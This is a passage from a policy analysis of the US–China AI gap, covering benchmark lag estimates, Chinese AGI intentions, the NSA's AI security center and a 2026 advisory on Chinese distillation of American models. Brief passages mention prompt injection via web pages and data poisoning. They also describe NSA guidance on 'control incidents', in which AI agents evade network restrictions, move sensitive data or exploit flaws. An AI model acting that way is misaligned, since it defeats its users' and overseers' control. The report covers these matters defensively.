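Two estimates from the autumn are much less useful. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at a record low of about 3%. A percentage can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising, and on an easy test even a weak model can come within 3% of the best. By contrast, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that export controls, immature Chinese chip technology and a crackdown on distillation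 could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

CAISI's tests, the best public evidence, put the leading released Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind US models in the spring and summer of 2026. Sullivan's figure of six months is in the middle of that range.

### Months, chips and customers

A lag in months measures how long ago the United States had an equally good model, not how much better American models are now. On CAISI's scale, American models gained roughly 460 points in the eight months before April 2026. If they gained twice as many in the next eight months and China stayed eight months behind, the gap would grow to about 920 points. American models' odds of solving a task would then be about 200 times those of Chinese models.

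China looks much further behind in compute than in models. Better algorithms and distillation help a laboratory catch up with fewer chips, and a follower spends less because others have already paid for the failed experiments. But compute also limits how many customers a company can serve and how many experiments it can run at once, so a country with few chips might match a rival's best model but be unable to run a million copies of it.

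Measures of adoption can put China level with the United States or ahead. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), from the bank's center for geopolitics, compares the two countries on policy, hardware, models, finance, energy, social and economic effects, and security. It concludes that the United States has a meaningful lead, but a narrower and more fragile one than most people think. The center does not estimate the lead in months, and its scorecard is based on judgment. The center thinks the United States is betting on having the best models, while China is betting on spreading cheaper ones through its economy and abroad.

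China's strategy doesn't require it to lead at the frontier. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, by up to 53%. A company that wants to sort customer complaints may not care that a better model exists. Williams (2026) suggests in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American focus on frontier models could be losing ground for this reason. The House report found that American businesses are increasingly adopting Chinese models, but that much of this use is hard to track, so nobody has a reliable measure of China's share.

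JPMorganChase's analysts believe the gap between models is narrower than benchmarks suggest. CAISI's results on DeepSeek V4 suggest the gap is wider, at least when compared with benchmarks that developers choose themselves. The bank's view is easier to defend for business customers, who care about price and reliability, than for hackers or scientists, who may need the best model available.

The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a lead of a few months is "effectively meaningless" militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. A country six months behind in models but two years faster at getting them to its troops would be ahead in military use of AI. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, since a small team can start using a new model on the day it comes out. It would also fail if the leading model could speed up the development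 of its successor.

An intelligence agency should therefore choose how to measure China's progress based on the decision at hand. Officials who need to protect hospitals from criminals should look at the best model that anyone can download. Those planning for a war over Taiwan need to know which models Chinese military units use. Those worried that China will reach AGI first need to know about its unreleased models and whether anyone in Beijing is trying to build AGI.

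### Is China trying to build AGI?

William Hannas and his colleagues at Georgetown University's CSET are the best-known advocates of the view that China is seeking AGI. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) wrote in *Wuhan's AI Development* that China and the United States are racing to build AGI, and that DeepSeek shares this aim with other Chinese companies, research institutes and the national government.

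Hannas and colleagues' main example is the inland city of Wuhan. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform there for "autonomously controllable AGI". A second institute, led by Peking University, followed in 2022. Its chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, used to be a professor in Los Angeles. He thinks real general intelligence needs "embodiment", which means learning from the world, or a close simulation of it, rather than only from a fixed body of text. His team has built a "social simulator" that models how people in a city behave. According to Hannas and colleagues, the plan is for AI to learn from the city while helping to run it, and then for the system to spread across China.

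This is good evidence that state-funded scientists want to build AGI, but the project's computing power is less impressive. Wuhan's AI Computing Center had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024, or 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If that is a 16-bit figure, it equals about 400 H100 chips. The whole city expected to have 30 exaflops in 2025, equal to about 30,000 H100s on the same assumption, but hundreds of companies and laboratories share that capacity. Hannas and colleagues would reply that the embodied approach is meant to work with little data and may not need huge clusters. That is possible, but then an analyst can't tell from small clusters whether the project is serious or underfunded.

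Zhu said the simulator would also help manage very large cities, including by monitoring how people move around. An official could therefore approve its budget for crowd control alone, without believing the claims about AGI.

In early 2025, ChinaTalk published a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic over whether China is seeking artificial general intelligence (AGI), and judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about government policy. Part of the disagreement is about the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for its development in spring 2023, and a couple of months later the party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, explained the term in the second sense. The phrase also appears in the names of Chinese institutes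 and plans, so an analyst who always translates it as AGI will overcount AGI programs.

Several Chinese companies have said they are seeking AGI, and the translation problem doesn't explain away their statements. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said "our destination is AGI", and Alibaba's chief executive called AGI the company's "ultimate goal", defining it as AI that can perform more than 80% of human capabilities. Alibaba also planned to spend 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) on computing over three years. The executives' statements may be partly meant to impress investors, and Alibaba can sell computing to ordinary customers if AGI never comes. Still, the companies have been clearer about AGI than the government has.

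The Skeptic's best evidence was how the Chinese state spent its money. The industry ministry funded projects labeled general AI, but they aimed for data centers with just 1,024 chips, and the ministry grouped them with the metaverse and humanoid robots. The Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years, but spread it across chips, robots, drones, new materials and biological manufacturing. China's chips were also scattered among many small clusters, although it probably had enough to build several very large ones. A government that expected AGI within a few years would have good reason to concentrate them.

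Some of the Skeptic's points are out of date. One was that investors didn't seem to believe in the technology, because no major Chinese AI start-up with outside investors was worth more than $3.3 billion. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 put Zhipu's market value at $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 and about $65 billion by July. Investors have clearly changed their minds about the company, though they may be betting on software sales rather than AGI.

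Beijing's stated policy has changed less. JPMorganChase's analysts say the new five-year plan aims to upgrade industry, make China more self-reliant in chips and put AI into every part of the economy. The plan also promotes "embodied intelligence", which Hannas and colleagues could count as support for their route to AGI, but which an economist would see as a plan for better factory robots. The House report says China's cabinet has ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". That shows China intends to win foreign users, which it can do without AGI if its models are good and cheap.

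Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' pursuit of other kinds of progress to constraints on their industry and Beijing's policy priorities. These two reasons have different implications for China's intent. If a chip shortage is keeping Chinese companies from building the largest models, they might change course as soon as they can get more chips, whereas a preference for industrial uses would probably persist. An American official deciding whether to relax export controls would want to know which reason matters more.

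Much of the dispute arises because the two sides have to prove different things. ChinaTalk applied a strict test for racing to AGI, looking for people who expected AI to surpass humans at almost everything within years rather than decades and who were investing accordingly. Hannas and colleagues need to show only that Chinese organisations, including the state, have AGI as a goal. The public evidence supports this weaker claim for several companies and state-funded institutes. It doesn't establish that Xi Jinping or the Politburo has ordered a race, and it gives little idea of what they would do if a Chinese laboratory appeared to be close to AGI.

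### What an official judgment would need

According to JPMorganChase's analysts, the Biden administration based policy on the assumptions that AGI was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China reached it first. Those assumptions can justify export controls even if China isn't trying to build AGI yet, since it might start. But a president considering a crash program, or an agreement to slow down, would need to know much more about China's plans.

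An official judgment would have to specify whose intentions it covered, because DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng could want AGI while the ministry that licenses the company's models wants obedient chatbots. The judgment would also have to define "seeking AGI" and give a date, because the phrase could describe anything from a research grant to a national emergency program.

Analysts would then need evidence that distinguishes between the views. Chip purchases are a poor guide because a country would buy chips for both AGI and factory robots. Xi's meetings with company founders are not much better. He met Liang after DeepSeek's breakthrough, but hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats. A secret order to pool the chips of Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei in a single project would be far stronger evidence, particularly if it came with a deadline and a budget that made no commercial sense.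 So would a record of senior leaders privately discussing how soon AI could replace most human researchers. ChinaTalk suggested watching for similar public signs, with the government or big investors both concentrating resources and changing how they talk about AI.

Analysts would also have to look for evidence that China is not racing to build AGI, such as Chinese leaders privately dismissing AGI as an American sales pitch or refusing a laboratory's request for a giant computing cluster. The agencies should want this evidence as much as evidence of a race, but it is easy to neglect because it doesn't lead to a warning.

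The annual threat assessments contain no judgment of this kind, and Ratcliffe and Ellis don't appear to have offered one either. The 2026 assessment mentions China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, but China could achieve that without trying to build AGI.

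## What does the NSA's AI security center do?

The NSA's AI security center protects American AI from foreign spies and hackers and warns companies and other agencies about threats to it. Its public mission does not include estimating how good Chinese AI is or when AGI will arrive.

### How it began

In 2023 the NSA finished an internal study of its future use of AI. The study identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security problem, according to Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). A thief who copies a model's parameters gets the trained model without paying to train it. A saboteur might corrupt the training data so that the model fails when someone relies on it.

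General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the center that September. Matishak reported in *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says* that he didn't say who would lead it or how large it might grow. Nakasone defined its subject as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". A model might learn the wrong thing from corrupted data, do the wrong thing because an attacker hid instructions in a web page, or reveal a secret to someone who words a request cleverly.

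The NSA's two main jobs are intercepting foreign communications and protecting American systems, and the center is part of the second. Breaking Defense reported that Nakasone put it inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with defence contractors and other companies, because he considered AI security "principally a cybersecurity responsibility". He also wanted the AI center to be the agency's focal point for using foreign intelligence about AI security. For example, if the NSA intercepted a message in which Chinese hackers discussed a firm that repairs an American AI laboratory's servers, the center could help warn the laboratory.

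Congress later put the center into law. The entry *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")* in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, lists the center's tasks as writing guidance on countering techniques for attacking AI systems and promoting the safe adoption of AI by defence contractors and managers of national security systems.

The NSA renamed its AI Security Center the Super Intelligence Security Center in October 2026, after a September executive order told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI. The center's work did not change. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page defines "SI security" in nearly the same way that Nakasone defined AI security, and the agency credits itself there with "decades-long SI expertise". It also declares that "SI is here", which a reader unaware of the order could easily take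 for an official judgment that machines had surpassed people.

### What it publishes

The NSA publishes its AI security guidance mostly with partner agencies, sometimes in the center's name and sometimes in its own. The main documents, from the lists kept by the NSA, are these:

| Date | Document | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | Security at each stage of developing, deploying and operating AI |
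| April 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Care by contractors and national security agencies when they run AI that someone else built |
| May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | Protection of the data used to train and operate AI |
| December 2025 | *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* | Safe use of AI in systems that control physical equipment |
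| April 2026 | *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Caution with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision |
| October 2026 | *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* | Plans to detect, contain and report incidents in which an AI agent acts outside its user's intent |

Most of this advice doesn't depend on how far behind China is. Some of the agency's other guidance is about protecting ordinary networks from attackers who use AI. A September 2026 guide recommends listing every device on a network, requiring more than a password to log in, and installing software fixes, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA shares cyber hygiene best practices*.

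The October document is much more concrete about loss of control than ODNI's March threat assessment, which only called human control "essential". The NSA (2026) and its partners define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that affect the real world and that its user didn't intend. Their examples are an agent that gets around restrictions on its network access, moves sensitive data where it shouldn't go, or breaks into a system through a flaw it discovered. They recommend ten practices for handling such incidents, especially during testing. However, they are advising organisations that test AI, and they don't estimate how often such incidents happen or address whether Chinese laboratories have them too.

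### Testing models for hacking ability

President Biden's October 2024 memorandum gave the center 120 days to develop the ability to run rapid classified tests of AI models, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). The deadline fell a month after Trump took office, and it is unclear whether the center met it. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reported that Trump rescinded Biden's national security framework for AI in June 2026. But he gave the NSA a similar job that month.

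Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed the NSA and other agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are good enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing, but Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that companies can't opt out of the NSA's assessment. The order assigns these duties to the NSA's director and doesn't mention the center, so it's unclear how much of the testing the center does.

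The White House had finalised the voluntary arrangement by early August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). Later that month, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said, "We want access to all the models," but didn't say whether any company had yet provided an unreleased one (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

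The White House left open-weight models out of the arrangement, even though Chinese companies were releasing increasingly capable ones, as Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) noted. The NSA can still measure those Chinese models because it can download them. The order calls for tests of "AI models" without limiting them to American ones. If the NSA ran the same secret tests on Moonshot's Kimi K3 and on an unreleased American model, it could compare the two countries directly, which National Intelligence Estimates usually don't do. The comparison would cover only hacking, and the order doesn't require anyone to make it.

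Outsiders can't check the NSA's tests for mistakes, just as they can't check CAISI's unpublished ones. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objected to giving an intelligence agency this role when it is unclear who will learn the results. The NSA may also hesitate to give a company bad news if it wants that company's model for its own operations. According to New York Times reporting relayed by Defense One, the agency was experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

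The testing could even make theft easier. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that collecting sensitive model details in government systems might attract hackers. It also warned that the review would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or 30 days was too short to find the risks.

### Helping laboratories keep their secrets

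A second presidential directive from June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, does name the center. According to the Congressional Research Service, the NSA must work through it, alongside ODNI and the Defense and Energy Departments, to help industry secure data centers and advanced AI. The agencies had 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with willing companies. LexBlog's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) says the partnerships should include activities such as sharing threat intelligence, staging mock attacks and helping to vet employees. Vetting matters because an employee may be able to copy files that an outside hacker couldn't reach.

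Congress ordered the NSA to write guidance on AI theft and sabotage, including strategies for detecting attacks and recovering from them, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025). The NSA may lend computing resources to companies and researchers who help. It can publish the guidance at a classified level, so the public might never see it. The NSA's list of guidance from late July to late November 2026 has no title that clearly matches.

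A bill from Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young would require the center to write a similar "security playbook". According to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*, the playbook should address stolen model weights, disloyal insiders and cyberespionage.

### What attempted thefts can reveal

Timothy Haugh, who succeeded Nakasone, said in 2024 that the agency could help by protecting intellectual property and defending models, according to an article on the website of the Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing. Assessing DeepSeek's progress would therefore fall outside the center's stated job. The center could still contribute to such an assessment, because what a foreign program tries to steal can show what it lacks.

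What hackers steal from an AI developer may indicate what their sponsor needs. If they copy a model's parameters, the sponsor may want its abilities immediately. If they take only the training software, the sponsor might have enough chips but be struggling to use them well. Stolen chip designs would suggest a hardware problem. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is also a clue. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and a third agency accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

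Such clues are easy to overinterpret. A laboratory might steal a training method just to compare it with its own. Suppose analysts think there is a 50% chance that a Chinese laboratory lacks a certain method. Suppose also that it would try to steal the method with a probability of 60% if it lacked it, and 30% if it already had a good one. An attempted theft should then raise the analysts' estimate only to about 67%:

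(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 67%

These numbers are made up, but the true effect could easily be smaller. Hackers often take whatever has the weakest protection, and a government might want an American model only to look for flaws in it. The NSA also learns only about the attempts that somebody notices, so a laboratory with no known thefts could be self-sufficient, or its hackers could be good enough to avoid detection.

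All-source analysts at the CIA and elsewhere still have to combine these clues with evidence about chips, money and people, and outsiders can't tell how much of the center's information reaches them. A reorganization of the NSA may change this. In September 2026, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the agency would replace its directorates with centers for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. The future of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center was unclear, though the NSA's website still listed the AI security center under it in early December. The new AI or China center may take on the job of judging Chinese laboratories, but Matishak's sources didn't say so.

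### The Five Eyes warning

The NSA gave its best-known public warning about frontier AI in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a statement issued on June 22 by the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Six cybersecurity leaders signed it, including David Imbordino, the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate. They wrote that they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and to transform both hacking and the defence against it, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

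They also said that adversaries were already using AI to move faster and that it was enabling less skilled people to carry out attacks. They said AI was also shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, attributed the change to frontier AI's ability to find and exploit such flaws at unprecedented speed and scale.

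The leaders asked organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet, install software fixes faster, deal with outdated equipment, control who can log in, and rehearse for a breach. They acknowledged that none of this was new. A company that had put off replacing an old system for years would have to treat the job as urgent.

The statement is hard to check as a forecast because "months" could mean three or twenty, and the leaders didn't describe the industry expectations they thought the models would exceed. They gave no probability and cited no evidence, which is understandable in a two-and-a-half-page appeal to company boards but would be a serious fault in an intelligence assessment. They didn't mention AGI or name any country. The second time they used "months", they were describing how quickly assumptions about cyber risk go out of date.

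Even so, the warning was far more urgent than the March threat assessment, whose section on hacking didn't mention AI at all. Between the two, Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview. Later events fit the warning fairly well, since the report that Zhipu's open-weight model rivalled Mythos Preview at building attack tools came in September.

The agency made a narrower judgment on December 2, after American companies disclosed discoveries made with AI that affect some of the encryption now in use. In a joint statement, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency assessed that recent advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to that encryption. Codebreaking is one of the NSA's specialities, so it should be able to check such discoveries itself, although the agencies consulted the companies for this assessment. Their wording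 doesn't rule out an immediate threat to a few systems. They also said adversaries would inevitably use advanced AI, but didn't estimate when China would have models that could make the same discoveries.

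## How strong is the agencies' case that Chinese labs copy American models?

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, one of the most detailed public accusations against Chinese AI companies. The agencies accused six companies of distilling American models and wrote that this was "the core—not merely a supplement" of how those companies develop AI. There is good evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but much weaker evidence that they depend on distillation.

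### How distillation works

Developers call the stronger model in distillation the "teacher" and the model that learns from its outputs the "student". Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the word "distillation" to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in which the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher assigns a 60% probability to "rain" and 30% to "snow" as the next word of a weather forecast, the student learns both numbers, which are more informative than the word "rain" alone.

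Companies that sell access to a model usually provide only the text it writes, so today a developer usually sends the teacher questions, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains the student to produce the rest. The student never receives the teacher's parameters, so this is quite different from stealing the model itself. Answers that include the reasoning are especially valuable, because the student can learn the steps as well as the conclusion.

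AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a small example that Reuters found in a Chinese paper from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. But distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and training the student model still requires chips.

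### What the agencies allege

The agencies allege that the six companies took billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges, starting in late 2024 or earlier. CyberInsider's account of the advisory includes a Claude version number in the details about Z.AI, also called Zhipu.

| Company | Period | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since at least late 2024 | Used versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok to make training data for its R1 and V3 models |
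| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Used Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen's software engineering, customer service and image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Used Claude and Gemini to improve the reasoning and software engineering of its M2 model |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Used Claude and GPT-5 versions to improve the coding and agentic abilities of its Step 4 model |
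| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |

According to the agencies, the companies reached the models through cloud providers, resellers and shared subscriptions, which helped them hide their identities and get around geographic restrictions. MiniMax allegedly also tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

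### Did the companies distil American models?

The agencies are specific about models and skills, but they don't explain how they know. For instance, they list 12 American models they say DeepSeek used, but they don't cite an account or an intercepted message that ties DeepSeek to any of them.

Much of the evidence probably came from American AI companies, since they hold the records of who asked their models what. OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese firms including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic had also accused Alibaba of running the largest campaign against Claude, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. At least four of the six firms had been publicly accused before the agencies published anything. The American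 companies can best see what happened on their own systems, but they compete with the firms they accuse.

The American labs' records can't support every allegation. Anthropic could see a suspicious group of accounts asking Claude a million coding questions, but not which Chinese model was trained on the answers. To conclude that Moonshot used Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, the agencies would need a source inside Moonshot, an intercepted message, or an inference from the timing and the similarity of the two models. An intercept would be far better evidence than a guess from timing, and a reader can't tell which kind of evidence the agencies had.

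The dates in the DeepSeek allegations also conflict. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled the 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September. DeepSeek can't have used either model for the original R1 or V3. It kept updating V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but then the period should extend beyond mid-2025. A smaller mistake is that the 18-entry list for Moonshot counts one model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and by its nickname, "Nano Banana." These mistakes are a reason to doubt that anyone checked the details carefully, though they don't show that the campaigns never happened.

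Better public evidence comes from Chinese researchers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored this material before training smaller Qwen models on it. The paper confirms the practice at one of the six companies, but not a hidden campaign against Claude later that year.

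The Chinese government's denials are hard to reconcile with those papers. In July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, China's Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations lacked any evidence. CSET's translators noted that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. The ministry pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, presumably because it left little time for copying. But developers can train on a teacher model's answers late in development, so we would also expect a short interval if distillation worked well.

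DeepSeek has given a narrower denial, saying that V3 used naturally occurring web data and that it did not intentionally use synthetic data generated by OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. This could still be true if the web data included ChatGPT answers that other people had posted. The denial also doesn't cover R1 or the use of data generated by Claude. None of the six companies responded to reporters' questions about the advisory.

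The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. On ODNI's scale, "likely" means a 55 to 80% chance, but the three agencies may not have been using that scale, because CISA isn't part of the intelligence community. The claim of awareness is also modest, since an official could learn about distillation by reading Alibaba's paper. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general but don't instruct companies to distil American models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* went further than the agencies and described the practice as "tacitly encouraged" by Beijing.

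### Did they break any rules or laws?

The agencies accept that distillation is a "legitimate and useful technique" but object to how the Chinese companies did it. In their summary, they accuse the Chinese companies of violating the American companies' terms of use. This is the easiest part of the case to prove if the agencies are right about how the Chinese companies got access. OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic does the same unless it has given permission. A Chinese laboratory that hid its location to train a rival to Claude would probably have broken at least two rules.

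Breaking a company's terms, however, is usually a matter for a civil lawsuit, and distillation itself isn't illegal. CyberScoop wrote that the government accused Chinese companies of distilling models "illegally", which goes further than the agencies' summary. American officials were more careful in private meetings in Chengdu in July, where Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property, according to three people who spoke to Reuters. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments.

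The agencies list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used, but it is an open-weight OpenAI model with a permissive licence, so Moonshot could have run it without committing any breach or opening an account.

Beijing's legal reply came the day after the advisory, in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry called the American companies' geographic restrictions unfair and accused Washington of a double standard, since American companies also distil Chinese models. But Chinese companies offer open-weight models for others to build on, so an American developer who trains on one may well have permission, which weakens the comparison. The ministry's argument works better against people who treat distillation itself as theft.

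The US government may never have to prove its case in court. Just Security published a proposal for escalating penalties, including export blacklists and sanctions, which the executive branch can impose without winning a lawsuit. A weak allegation could therefore do a company serious damage.

### Is distillation the core of Chinese AI?

The agencies state this claim as fact, with no probability or confidence level. They explain their reasoning in one sentence, writing that the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns indicate that distillation is the critical core of the companies' work.

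Large-scale distillation is weak evidence that a company couldn't build good models without it, because the company might distil just because it is cheap. The sophistication of the distillation isn't much better as evidence, because American companies try to block it and anyone who wants even a small benefit from it has to hide well.

"Billions of tokens" is also less than it sounds. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. If its share of the distilled material was 10 billion tokens, that would equal about 0.07% of V3's training data.

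But the same arithmetic can understate the importance of copying, because a worked solution to a hard problem is far more useful to a developer than an average web page. The Shanghai researchers thought 10,750 examples were enough to be useful for a model with 72 billion parameters. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post arguing that people exaggerate the effect of distillation, still calls training on frontier models' outputs a fantastic way to get a model started on reasoning. The volume of data is therefore not enough to determine how much the Chinese companies depend on distillation.

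A laboratory could measure how much its model depends on the outputs of American models by training two copies, one with those outputs and one without, and testing both. If an American agency obtained those results from inside DeepSeek or Moonshot, it would have good grounds for judging how dependent the laboratory was. It would also learn a lot from a message in which engineers discussed what to do if they lost access to Claude.

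Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, made the best-known case against the claim in April, at a House hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Chan called the distillation campaigns serious and wanted the United States to prevent them, but testified that they "do not fully explain" Chinese progress. Distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and American researchers recognise Chinese laboratories' published methods as genuine innovations.

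DeepSeek, for example, developed a method that reduces the computation needed for attention, the process by which a model determines which earlier words matter to the next one. Z.AI adopted that method. Moonshot designed a model structure that handles up to a million tokens at once with much less computation. Chinese companies also make heavy use of designs that activate only part of a model for each token, and they store parameters with fewer digits to save memory.

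These innovations show that Chinese laboratories employ capable researchers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they mainly copy. But most of Chan's examples make models cheaper to run, and a company could invent a cheaper design and still rely on Claude to teach its model to write good software. Chan also testified five months before the agencies published their allegations, so Chan was not responding to the evidence in them. The phrase "do not fully explain" would be accurate even if distillation explained most of the progress.

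Reuters found the same disagreement in November. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with how Chinese developers work said distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side is neutral, since the official had been part of a dispute with China over the practice and people close to the developers may want to protect their reputation.

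The official's claim also differs from the one in the advisory, and it could be right even if the three agencies were wrong. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is six months behind with distillation and would be ten months behind without it. Distillation would then account for the entire four-month reduction in the gap, though the laboratory would have produced most of the model's ability itself.

### The $5.6 million model

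The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost "misleading" because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek got through distillation. The Next Web saw this as an attack on the figure that had persuaded investors a frontier model could be cheap.

They are right that the figure is a poor guide to the cost of developing such a model. DeepSeek calculated it in its technical report on V3 by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report said the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

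The complaint about missing data is less convincing. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a strong American model's answers in 2025, 10 billion tokens would have cost $150,000, adding less than 3% to the $5.6 million. The dates also weaken the complaint, because DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and at least eight of the 12 American models on the agencies' list came out later.

Perhaps the agencies meant what DeepSeek would have had to pay for equally good data from another source, which could be much more. For example, a million worked answers from human specialists at $50 each would cost $50 million. If the agencies meant this, distillation could have saved DeepSeek a lot of money, but their argument depends on an estimate they don't give.

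### The House report

The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP returned to the question in their joint report of November 20. The Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) lists possible unauthorised distillation among the subjects of the investigation. The two committees found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms are helping to supply the data. The chairmen wrote in their foreword that Beijing is using "stolen intelligence to close the gap".

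"Much of" is a weaker claim than "the core", and easier to defend. But the report is only partly independent confirmation, because the committees drew on the September advisory, received classified briefings and consulted American AI developers. Some of the same evidence may have reached them by all three routes. The classified briefings could have contained stronger evidence, which would be a reason to give the chairmen's view some extra weight.

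The word "apparent" raises the different possibility that distilled models look better than they are. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, suggested the same in April when he said distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios. A distilled model might learn to answer the kinds of question in public tests but do badly on unfamiliar work. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 did much worse on an unpublished test fits this idea, though training too closely on public tests can also produce that result.

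The chairmen can't rely heavily on this argument, because they also warn that Z.AI's newest model builds cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. If those tools work against real software, the model is dangerous whether or not its developers copied that ability from an American model.

### What would happen if China lost access?

Each view of how much distillation matters implies a different future for the gap, which public estimates put at roughly half a year.

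| View of distillation | Who holds it | What it implies if access ended |
|---|---|---|
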